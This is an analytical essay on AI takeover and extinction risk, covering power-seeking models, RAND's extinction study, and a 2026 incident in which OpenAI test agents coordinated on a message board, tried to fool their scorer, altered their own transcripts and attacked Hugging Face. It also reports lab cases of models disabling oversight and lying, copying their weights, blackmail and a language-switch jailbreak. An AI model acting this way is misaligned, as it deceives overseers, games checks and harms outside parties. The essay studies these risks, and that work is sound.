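Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gallow's hypothetical AI, Sia, can care about what she does as well as how things turn out, so she might prefer calculating pi to fighting humanity. Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome. He accepts that an AI might dislike seeking power, but points out that someone who knew nothing about its goals should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking power. Developers know more than that, because they choose the training and can try to make an AI dislike taking power. Whether they succeed matters more than what an AI with random goals would do.

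### Wanting more and wanting everything

An AI could want more power without wanting enough power to threaten humanity. Thorstad says he wants money because it would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because the idea doesn't appeal to them, not only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without destroying all its rivals, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

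The argument that advanced AI would cause human extinction depends on the AI seeking nearly all available resources. An AI that sought only a few more computers could buy or steal them, and would have no reason to cover the Earth in factories, which is the main way an indifferent AI might kill everyone.

A simple inequality shows what separates the two. Suppose an AI judges outcomes by its own goals, and gives complete control a value of 1 and a failed takeover a value of 0. Let q be its chance of success, s the value of what it can get while people stay in charge, and k the cost to it of doing something it dislikes. It tries to take over only if

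q − k > s

Take three AIs that each have a 60 percent chance of success:

| AI | s | k | Tries to take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as many paperclips as possible | 0.01 | 0 | Yes |
| Wants to finish a project that people already support | 0.95 | 0 | No |
| Wants as many paperclips as possible but strongly dislikes taking control | 0.01 | 0.7 | No |

If the chance of success rose to 99 percent, the second AI would try too, even though its goal had not changed. Modest goals therefore give less protection as AIs become more powerful. The third AI would also try, because 0.99 − 0.7 = 0.29, which is greater than 0.01.

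The third AI would hold back at those odds only if its k were at least 0.98. A dislike of taking control therefore protects people from a very powerful AI only if the dislike outweighs nearly everything the AI could gain.

Tarsney writes that near-absolute power will tempt most agents of this kind unless their prospects are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking power. People who fear superintelligence expect q to be close to 1. In that case, Thorstad's comparison with ordinary people is less reassuring, because nobody has ever had the chance to rule the world. Matthew Barnett made the same point about AIs that imitate people.

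### Whether training produces such goals

Researchers have trained many simple systems that ended up with the wrong goal. Thorstad describes one that earned rewards for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head, which hid the tomatoes from view, and stopped watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

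He accepts that such mistakes will continue, but doubts that they will become catastrophic. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned. An AI would threaten humanity only if it cared far too little about people losing power, or wanted something else so much that it outweighed their loss.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand instructions much better than these simple systems did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone tumours so that it could test treatments. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

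The answer shows that GPT-4o can recognise a terrible plan when asked about it. It is weaker evidence of what an AI would do if a forbidden action looked like the only way to complete its task. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators, including Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

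OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents given them started looking for ways to cheat.

In doing so, they discovered one another. On 8 July, one agent started an unauthorised message board and asked for help with its impossible task. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

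The agents soon had a way to produce the data they needed, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up that check. Dozens or hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and one of them coordinated much of the work. Some tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

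The attack grew out of this work, and about 700 agents took part. Agents joined even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

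These findings are limited because METR relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Redwood Research adds that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation covered neither, so it is better evidence of what the agents did that week than of whether they had longer-term aims.

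### Two explanations of the attack

One explanation is that this was an early case of instrumental power-seeking. To achieve an ordinary goal, the agents gained allies, information and access that nobody had given them. They also tried to hide what they were doing. METR found that by working together they achieved things none of them could have achieved alone.

The other explanation is that the agents pursued a narrow task too hard and had no lasting aim. This would make the attack a large case of reward hacking, which fits METR's conclusion about the agents' motive. One of the models involved was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and a persistent agent given an impossible task is likely to try other approaches.

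Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. This might suggest they cared about more than their own scores. But some of them believed they had already seen something that would disqualify them, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

The two explanations overlap, because extra power can be useful even for a narrow task, but they imply different behavior once the task is over. Researchers could check for this difference by telling agents partway through a similar test that they had already passed. Agents with a narrow aim should stop, while agents with a lasting one might try to keep their access or prepare for the next test. If agents accepted a lower score to keep their access, that would be even stronger evidence of a lasting aim.

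Researchers could also give agents full marks for correctly reporting that a task was impossible. The narrow explanation would be more likely if the cheating then stopped, and less likely if agents doing unrelated work, such as accounting, kept gathering access they didn't need. An agent that could detect the test might behave differently, so the results would be more reliable if it couldn't.

A similar experiment could help explain why a Claude model resorted to blackmail, one of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares cite. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate what "motives" were behind the most serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

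For now, the narrow explanation fits the July attack better. It is not very comforting, because it would mean the agents harmed an outside company without having any lasting aim. The two explanations would also differ less if companies gave agents longer tasks, since an agent told to run a business for ten years would have a reason to protect its access for that long.

### How human-like an AI's motives must be

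Carlsmith has also asked how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe. The inequality above suggests that a few particular features matter more than overall resemblance. An AI with motives no person would recognise could be safe if people could easily satisfy them, or if it disliked taking control enough. Very human motives could be dangerous if the AI resembled a dictator, or an ordinary person with an opportunity no ordinary person has ever had.

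An AI may also be safe without sharing every human value. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an AI that lacks only a liking for novelty ruins the future because it controls it. The same AI might do little harm if it left people in charge, since they could notice the problem and correct it.

An AI's dislike of taking control would have to hold in situations it never met in training. If OpenAI penalised what its agents did in July, the agents might learn to stay within their authority, or only to avoid that kind of attack. To find out which, OpenAI could give the retrained agents an impossible task of a different kind, with a different forbidden shortcut. Thorstad expects AIs to learn the narrower lesson less often as they become more capable and train in a wider range of situations. If the retrained agents didn't take the new shortcut, that would be evidence for his view.

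## Whether an AI could defeat humanity and kill everyone

An AI with the goal of taking control would still need a way to do it. The previous section did not settle the value of q, the AI's chance of success. Many critics of the fear of superintelligence expect q to be close to 0.

Defeating humanity is also a different achievement from killing everyone. An AI would defeat humanity if it gained decisive power, meaning so much power that people could no longer stop it. To kill everyone, it would have to reach the last survivors, wherever they lived. An AI could rule eight billion living people, and an AI too weak to rule anyone might still help to cause a disaster that nobody survived. If D is an AI gaining decisive power and X is extinction caused by AI, then

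P(X) = P(D) × P(X if D) + P(not D) × P(X if not D)

Suppose the chance of an AI gaining decisive power is 10 percent, and extinction follows in 25 percent of those cases, as Greenblatt guesses. Suppose also that the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent if no AI gains such power. Extinction after a takeover then adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, and extinction without one adds only 0.09. If the chance of decisive power were instead 0.1 percent, those figures would be about 0.03 and 0.1, so most of the risk would come from extinction without a takeover. The best-known study of whether AI could kill everyone is mostly about extinction without a takeover, while its critics mostly worry about extinction after one.

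### Intelligence, speed and numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a modern military fighting an army from the 1800s illustrates an advantage in intelligence, where the stronger side has weapons and tactics that the weaker side has not thought of. But AIs could have a large advantage even if each one was no cleverer than a good human expert. An AI that thought 50 times as fast as a person would do about a year's thinking every week. A company could run as many copies as its computers could support, and each copy would start with everything the original knew, whereas a human expert takes decades to educate. Together, a hundred thousand copies would do about 100,000 years of expert work in a week.

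Copies of an AI might also cooperate more easily than human conspirators do. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined in within days without any person asking them to.

An AI would not have to kill most people to defeat humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants.

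The example of the Dutch surrender leaves out the German army, which had already invaded. Britain did not surrender, although bombing killed roughly 40,000 people there over the following year. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy with soldiers ready to take over, and an AI would need an equivalent, either robots or people who worked for it. The Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people, or manipulate the media until few people wanted to resist. The finding that AI out-persuaded debate champions makes manipulation more credible, although winning a debate is much easier than persuading whole countries to give up control.

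### What intelligence does not replace

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them built or ran factories. A hundred thousand copies of a brilliant physicist would have finished the calculations sooner, but the project would still have needed the factories and the electricity to run them.

This is the main objection to the argument from intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power for this reason, and Richards and colleagues argue in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that a superintelligence would have to overcome many physical limits before it could "go rogue". Even the superintelligence that Soares imagines starting from almost nothing would at first need tools and materials that people control, and people could interfere while it was still weak.

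But an AI would not need to build its own factories if people gave it control of theirs, and companies have commercial reasons to give AI more access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of an AI's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: the importance of the systems it works with, what it can access, and what it has permission to do. An AI that manages cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the two are equally intelligent. The objection is therefore strong against an AI that starts with nothing, but much weaker against one that already runs a large part of the economy.

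### What present systems can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that current systems show early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. These abilities include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, evading oversight, and continuing to operate when people try to shut them down. Experts don't agree on exactly which combination an AI would need.

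Researchers have seen simple forms of several of these abilities in laboratories. When they told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, researchers led a model to believe that some files were its own code and weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the model copied them to new servers. Models also regularly recognise when they are being tested, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. But models that behave in these ways usually fail at something basic or get caught. To escape human control, a system would have to combine several such abilities over a long period in the real world.

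The report, published in February, says that agents reliably fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress. That account quickly became outdated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring longer time horizons. Most of these tasks are also tidier than running a secret project while many people try to stop it.

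*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still says that AI systems do not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, though evidence of those abilities is growing. It relies on the *International AI Safety Report* for this judgement, so it is not an independent check. It also points out that somebody could deliberately release an AI, which would then not need to escape, and recommends continuous monitoring of systems as good at hacking as Claude Mythos.

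Self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers, matters because switching off one computer would not stop an AI running on thousands of others. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for this ability in the third quarter of 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and then to keep their access.

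These results are a year old, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes the improvement in self-replication as fast. But the UK AI Security Institute warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the findings by the law firm CMS, reported that there was not yet any evidence of models attempting self-replication spontaneously.

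The attack on Hugging Face doesn't show that the agents could survive on their own, because they ran on computers that OpenAI provided. None of the evidence here suggests that a present system could defeat humanity, but the abilities needed to do so are improving quickly enough that the same evidence is only weak evidence about systems several years from now.

### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

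*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon, examines only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for any tool an AI might use. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining three threats.

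| Threat | What RAND found | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered pathogens | Could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive |
| Malicious geoengineering | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help to cause it | The AI would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

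**Nuclear weapons.** RAND thinks that even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. Edward Geist, also of RAND, agrees that today's weapons probably could not cause extinction, but according to The Debrief, he told a panel that a country could apparently build an arsenal that might. RAND's finding also doesn't make an AI-assisted nuclear war unlikely. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that the full study treats two routes to such a war as serious risks: an AI deceiving the people who decide whether to launch, and an AI gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems.

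**Pathogens.** RAND considers a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger. An AI would have to find these communities and kill the people in them some other way. By then it might have lost its electricity, because the people who ran the power stations would be dead or in hiding.

RAND thinks ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. Geoengineering that deliberately heated the planet with much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave them nowhere to go. RAND called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. But the threat exists with or without AI, and someone would probably notice the work and stop it.

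RAND found that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these ways:

- It would need the aim of causing extinction, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident.
- It would need control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories.
- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing.
- It would need to carry on without people, since it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

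RAND expects the attempt to fail if the AI lacks any of the four. But developers might create an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally. RAND concludes that causing extinction would be immensely challenging but cannot be ruled out.

This result is useful, but weaker than the headline "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy" might suggest. RAND examined only three threats, and the Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to them. RAND also recognises that an attacker might combine several threats, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. The hypothesis is hard to refute, too, because nobody can describe a future attack conclusively. RAND's failure to find an easy way for an AI to kill everyone is evidence that there isn't one among familiar threats, but it is only weak evidence about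 technologies that nobody has invented.

### Whether an AI could get help, and hide it

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, and Soares also discussed the need for human help in a September 2026 CNN report carried by Scripps News. Larsen finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Many scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so an unusual suggestion might not seem suspicious. Soares thinks an AI might not need a person if it could use an automated biological laboratory.

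Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both biology and computer science, replies that a design is only the first step. He compares the work to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the model collapse. He argues that if biology were as easy as Larsen and Soares suppose, drug design would be easy too. He adds that designs for chemical weapons are openly available, but the weapons are rare because laws and police control the supplies needed to make them.

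Some of this evidence favours Larsen. Transformer reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one difficult kind of virus work with AI as with the internet alone. Lack of expertise may therefore be less of a barrier than it used to be. But a feasible plan is far from a weapon, let alone one that could kill everyone, and Xing's point about drug design remains strong. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than a human biologist, but it would probably still need to run experiments, which take time and can attract attention.

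The scale of the help matters too. Suppose a plan needs n people, and each has an independent chance r of discovering its purpose and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is

P(secret) = (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

If r is 1 percent, a plan with 10 helpers stays secret about 90 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 helpers about once in 23,000 times. An AI might lower r by giving each person a task that looked harmless, but hiding a huge industrial effort would still be much harder than deceiving one scientist. Larsen's scenario is therefore most convincing as a way for an AI to start a disaster. RAND's objection about isolated communities still applies to the claim that the AI could then kill everyone.

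Another safeguard for nuclear weapons is that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, according to Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but somebody had to carry it in. The barrier makes such attacks harder, but one person can help an attacker get past it.

### What changes once an AI is in control

In RAND's study, an AI attacks a functioning world, where people can notice the attack and respond. The most important objection, from the Existential Risk Observatory, is that an AI could take control first and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In the online discussion of this reply, a defender of the view gives the AI "billions of years".

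In that case, most of RAND's four requirements would already be met or would no longer apply. An AI in control would already command the key physical systems and would not need to hide anything from people who could not stop it. If its machines could maintain themselves, it would not need human help either. It might not even need to intend to cause extinction. RAND's scenarios require that intent because someone would have to carry out a difficult attack in secret, but an AI that ran the world's industry could overheat the planet as a side effect.

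A reader of the Observatory's reply objected that it changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. The objection is fair to RAND, but it doesn't support using the study as general reassurance about extinction. RAND assessed whether an AI could kill everyone while people were still in charge of the world, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that AI would cause extinction usually assumes that people have already lost control.

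Dispersed survivors make it much harder for an attack on a functioning world to kill everyone, because the attacker has little time to find them. In Rodriguez's example of 800 separate groups, an attack that gave each group a 99 percent chance of dying out would leave eight groups alive on average. If each had 10,000 people, there would be 80,000 survivors, many more than the few thousand Vermeer thinks could eventually revive the species.

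An AI in control could succeed with much less effective methods because it could keep trying. Suppose it found and killed only 5 percent of the remaining groups each year, and the groups' fates were independent. The expected number left after t years would be

N(t) = 800 × 0.95<sup>t</sup>

| Years after the AI takes control | Expected number of groups left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 479 |
| 50 | 62 |
| 100 | 5 |
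| 200 | 0.03 |

After 200 years, the chance that even one group remained would be only about 3 percent. Dispersal would slow the killing but not prevent it. If an AI's industry made the whole planet uninhabitable, dispersal would not even slow the killing, because the AI would not have to find anyone.

The calculation assumes that the survivors never form new groups. If they formed them as quickly as the AI found the old ones, the total would not fall. Rats still live in most cities, despite humans' technological advantage and centuries of effort to get rid of them. A superintelligence might be far more thorough, but it would need a reason to keep looking for people who no longer threatened it, and many who expect a takeover doubt that it would have one.

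The defender of the Observatory's view also claims that many genocides show how easy it is to kill a population once someone controls it. The history is less clear. Nazi Germany controlled most of Europe and murdered about two-thirds of its Jews. Many of the others survived because they hid, escaped abroad, or were still alive when foreign armies defeated Germany. If an AI controlled the entire world, people would have no foreign country to escape to and no foreign army to rescue them. The claim is therefore more convincing for complete and lasting control than for a partial takeover, with some countries still fighting.

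This also affects which precautions would work. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on the most dangerous gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These would make it harder for an AI or a person to attack a functioning world, but they would do much less against an AI that had already taken control, since it could build new weapons and shut down the monitoring.

### Machines that could do without people

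An AI that killed everyone before it could run power stations and make computer chips would soon stop working. If it wanted to survive, it would have a strong reason to wait until machines could do all this work. RAND, Soares, and Richards and colleagues disagree about how likely extinction is, but they all treat AI's ability to keep itself running without people as a crucial step. It is one of RAND's four requirements and one of Richards and colleagues' checkpoints. Soares worries about robots that can build energy infrastructure and factories, which can then make more robots. In the CNN report carried by Scripps News, he warns that people might "silently cross the point of no return", after which the AIs could refuse to let anyone turn them off.

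The world does not look close to that point. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Optimus, his company's humanlike robot, and nobody has built robots that can reproduce themselves without people. But companies already want robots that can run mines, factories and power stations, so an AI that was waiting for such machines might only have to help develop them, rather than steal them or build them in secret.

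## Whether warnings would come in time to change course

Soares fears that people could pass the point of no return without noticing it. If so, they would have to recognise the danger and act on it before then. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they will. They think lessons from weaker AIs won't be enough to make a superintelligence safe, and that people respond badly to shocks. The events of 2026 are the best evidence so far on how people respond.

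### Only one try

Developers can safely learn from an AI's failures only while it is too weak to take over. Once it is strong enough, a single failure could leave them no chance to correct it. Methods that developers worked out on weak systems must therefore succeed the first time they use them on a strong one.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes three comparisons that Yudkowsky and Soares use to show how hard this would be. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than a reactor's operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an opponent looking for a weakness nobody thought of, and in this case the opponent might be the AI.

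The comparison with security matters most, because a misaligned AI might behave well until it expected a takeover to work. Suppose a developer thinks an AI is equally likely to be loyal or to be waiting for its chance. Let h be the probability that a waiting AI gives itself away in any one test. If it passes n independent tests, the chance that it is waiting is

P(waiting) = (1 − h)<sup>n</sup> / (1 + (1 − h)<sup>n</sup>)

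If h is 20 percent, ten clean tests reduce the developer's suspicion from 50 percent to about 10 percent. If h is 1 percent, the same ten tests reduce it only to about 47 percent, and reaching 10 percent would take more than 200 tests. If the AI never gives itself away, no number of tests helps. Whether warnings come in time therefore depends largely on whether AIs learn to hide their intentions before or after they become able to take over.

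### Whether the argument needs a sudden jump

In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier says she is worried about superintelligence but thinks this argument relies on an assumption that the book barely defends. She argues that people would have only one try if present AIs were so different from a superintelligence that studying them taught nothing. If AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, she expects more than one. She points out that AIs have spent plenty of time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once predicted they would spend almost none there. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly finds no support for a distinct "before" and "after" in the evidence so far, which shows continuous but exponential growth.

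Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied on the forum LessWrong that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. People already know a lot about flying spacecraft, but they would still get only one chance, because failure would kill everyone. Harms thinks research on present AIs is useful but insufficient. He likens it to fighting the easy enemies in a video game, which makes a player stronger but doesn't give them a second attempt at the last fight.

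Collier replied in the comments that she had overstated the role of an intelligence explosion, but she still thinks the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity". Harms's dangerous AI can take over the world by definition, and Collier doubts that every misaligned superintelligence would fit that definition. She expects a wide range of AIs that surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity alone, and thinks the outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AIs responded. She would agree that there is an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die, but she objects to the claim that everyone will.

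They also disagree about the book's fictional AI, Sable. Its developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and it develops a way of thinking that defeats their safeguards. Collier sees this as a sudden jump. One of her critics replies that earlier AIs in the story had similar thoughts but weren't clever enough to act on them. The critic adds that the book gives real examples of safeguards failing. For example, in late 2022 companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking for forbidden content in Portuguese.

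The Portuguese example shows that a safeguard can fail without any leap in intelligence. But people survived that failure and could learn from it, and Collier expects the same of later failures.

Paul Christiano, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. ("Foom" is slang for a very fast intelligence explosion.) This seems right. The first crewed Moon landing was a single critical try, and it succeeded after engineers had rehearsed nearly every step on earlier flights. Those engineers did not face a system that might try to deceive them, however, so the example shows only that having one try need not mean failure.

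### Using each AI to help with the next

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the period that matters most. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his review of their book, where he says that sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, although AI might still go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years. During that time, he argues, people could use huge amounts of AI labour. They would align or control an AI slightly below human level, then work with it on the next one, and so on, rather than having to align a superintelligence on their own.

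The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that the book doesn't rely on a sudden leap. He says its thesis is that flaws people can tolerate in a weak AI would be catastrophic in a superhuman one. He also thinks that progress people call slow is still fast enough that they effectively get one try. But he doesn't share the book's near-certainty, and he sees a major source of hope in the time people get with AIs whose intelligence is between the village idiot's and Einstein's.

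Kraus reports a more direct reply to MacAskill from Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that an AI able to work out how to align a superintelligence would itself be too intelligent and dangerous to trust. They also say that people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

The reply is too strong if it means that AIs can't help at all, since people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. But MacAskill's plan does require each generation of AI to be aligned well enough to help with the next. Suppose there are ten generations between human level and superintelligence, and each has a 95 percent chance of meeting that requirement. The chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. If developers noticed and repaired half of the failures, it would rise to about 78 percent.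 To reach 90 percent, each generation would need about a 99 percent chance. Moving gradually therefore helps mainly if people notice failures and stop to fix them, which takes time.

### How progress could accelerate or fade

An intelligence explosion could take that time away. A simple model shows what it would require. Divide AI progress into steps, each of which improves AI by the same amount. Let T be the time one step takes, f the factor by which the better AI speeds up research, and d the factor by which the next step is harder. The next step then takes

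T × d / f

If f is greater than d, each step is shorter than the one before, and progress accelerates. If f is smaller than d, each step takes longer, and the acceleration fades. In this example, the first step takes a year and each later step is one and a half times as hard as the last:

| Step | Months if AI doubles research speed each time (f = 2) | Months if AI adds a fifth each time (f = 1.2) |
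|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 5 | 23 |
| 5 | 4 | 29 |

In the middle column, even an unlimited number of steps would take no more than four years in total. That could not happen in practice, because bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes would slow progress at some point. But a government that needed a year to respond to a warning would be one step behind at the start and three behind by the fifth step.

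Progress can also accelerate because people spend more on it. Suppose growing investment speeds up research by another factor of 1.5 at each step. Even with the weaker feedback in the right-hand column, each step would then take about five-sixths as long as the one before. Once investment stopped growing, the steps would get longer again. Accelerating progress alone therefore doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun.

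In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI systems across the industry were getting better at building the next generation of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agrees that current systems show signs of taking part in their own development. But according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he attributes OpenAI's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation.

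Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI that year. This is compatible with Claude doing a growing share of Anthropic's research, because AI can take on more of the work without making the whole process twice as fast.

These findings make it unlikely that an intelligence explosion is already under way, but they are weaker evidence about the next few years. In the model, if f rose from 1.4 to 1.6, each step would be shorter than the last instead of longer. Pachocki thinks that as early as 2027, AI may help find improvements in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model.

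### How companies responded in 2026

Kraus also criticises the book for assuming that society will move towards superintelligence without recognising the danger. In the Sable story, intelligence agencies detect the AI's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus expects real disruptions to alarm people and perhaps lead governments to act.

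The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested this. Unlike the agencies in the story, people discovered within weeks that AI agents were responsible. But OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. The agents had used message boards in training, and, as Mowshowitz points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI noticed this only after the attack.

The responses that followed were larger than any after the 2023 call for a pause. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. In September it dropped plans to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse in safety tests. Giving up a finished product was a bigger sacrifice than a short pause.

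The attack also helped change the mind of Dario Amodei, the head of a rival company. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", as a real reversal. Amodei still considers the 2023 call for a pause premature, because studying the risks of that period's models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now wants to slow down because AI is helping to build AI and because of the attack.

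Employees and rivals were discussing a slowdown too. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for preparations in case one became necessary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Agreement would be difficult. OpenAI was also struggling with demand that week, and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra.

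### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, revealing that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). He calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reprinted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He says that no incident caused it.

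UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

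*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original date and won't see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides whether its security is good enough. Meanwhile, the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November. Its shares had started trading eleven days before the essay and rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them at the time.

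Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its filing for investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The filing counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. But according to the filing, the delay was meant to protect the model from theft, which is a narrower aim than making sure it is aligned. The delay is therefore good evidence that a company will give up some speed as a precaution, but weaker evidence that it would stop if it found signs of misalignment.

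### Attempts to set limits in advance

Both companies' leaders now say that voluntary restraint by one company is not enough. Amodei proposes five principles for American law. Under them, companies would have to assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

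*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the other two principles as a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety work.

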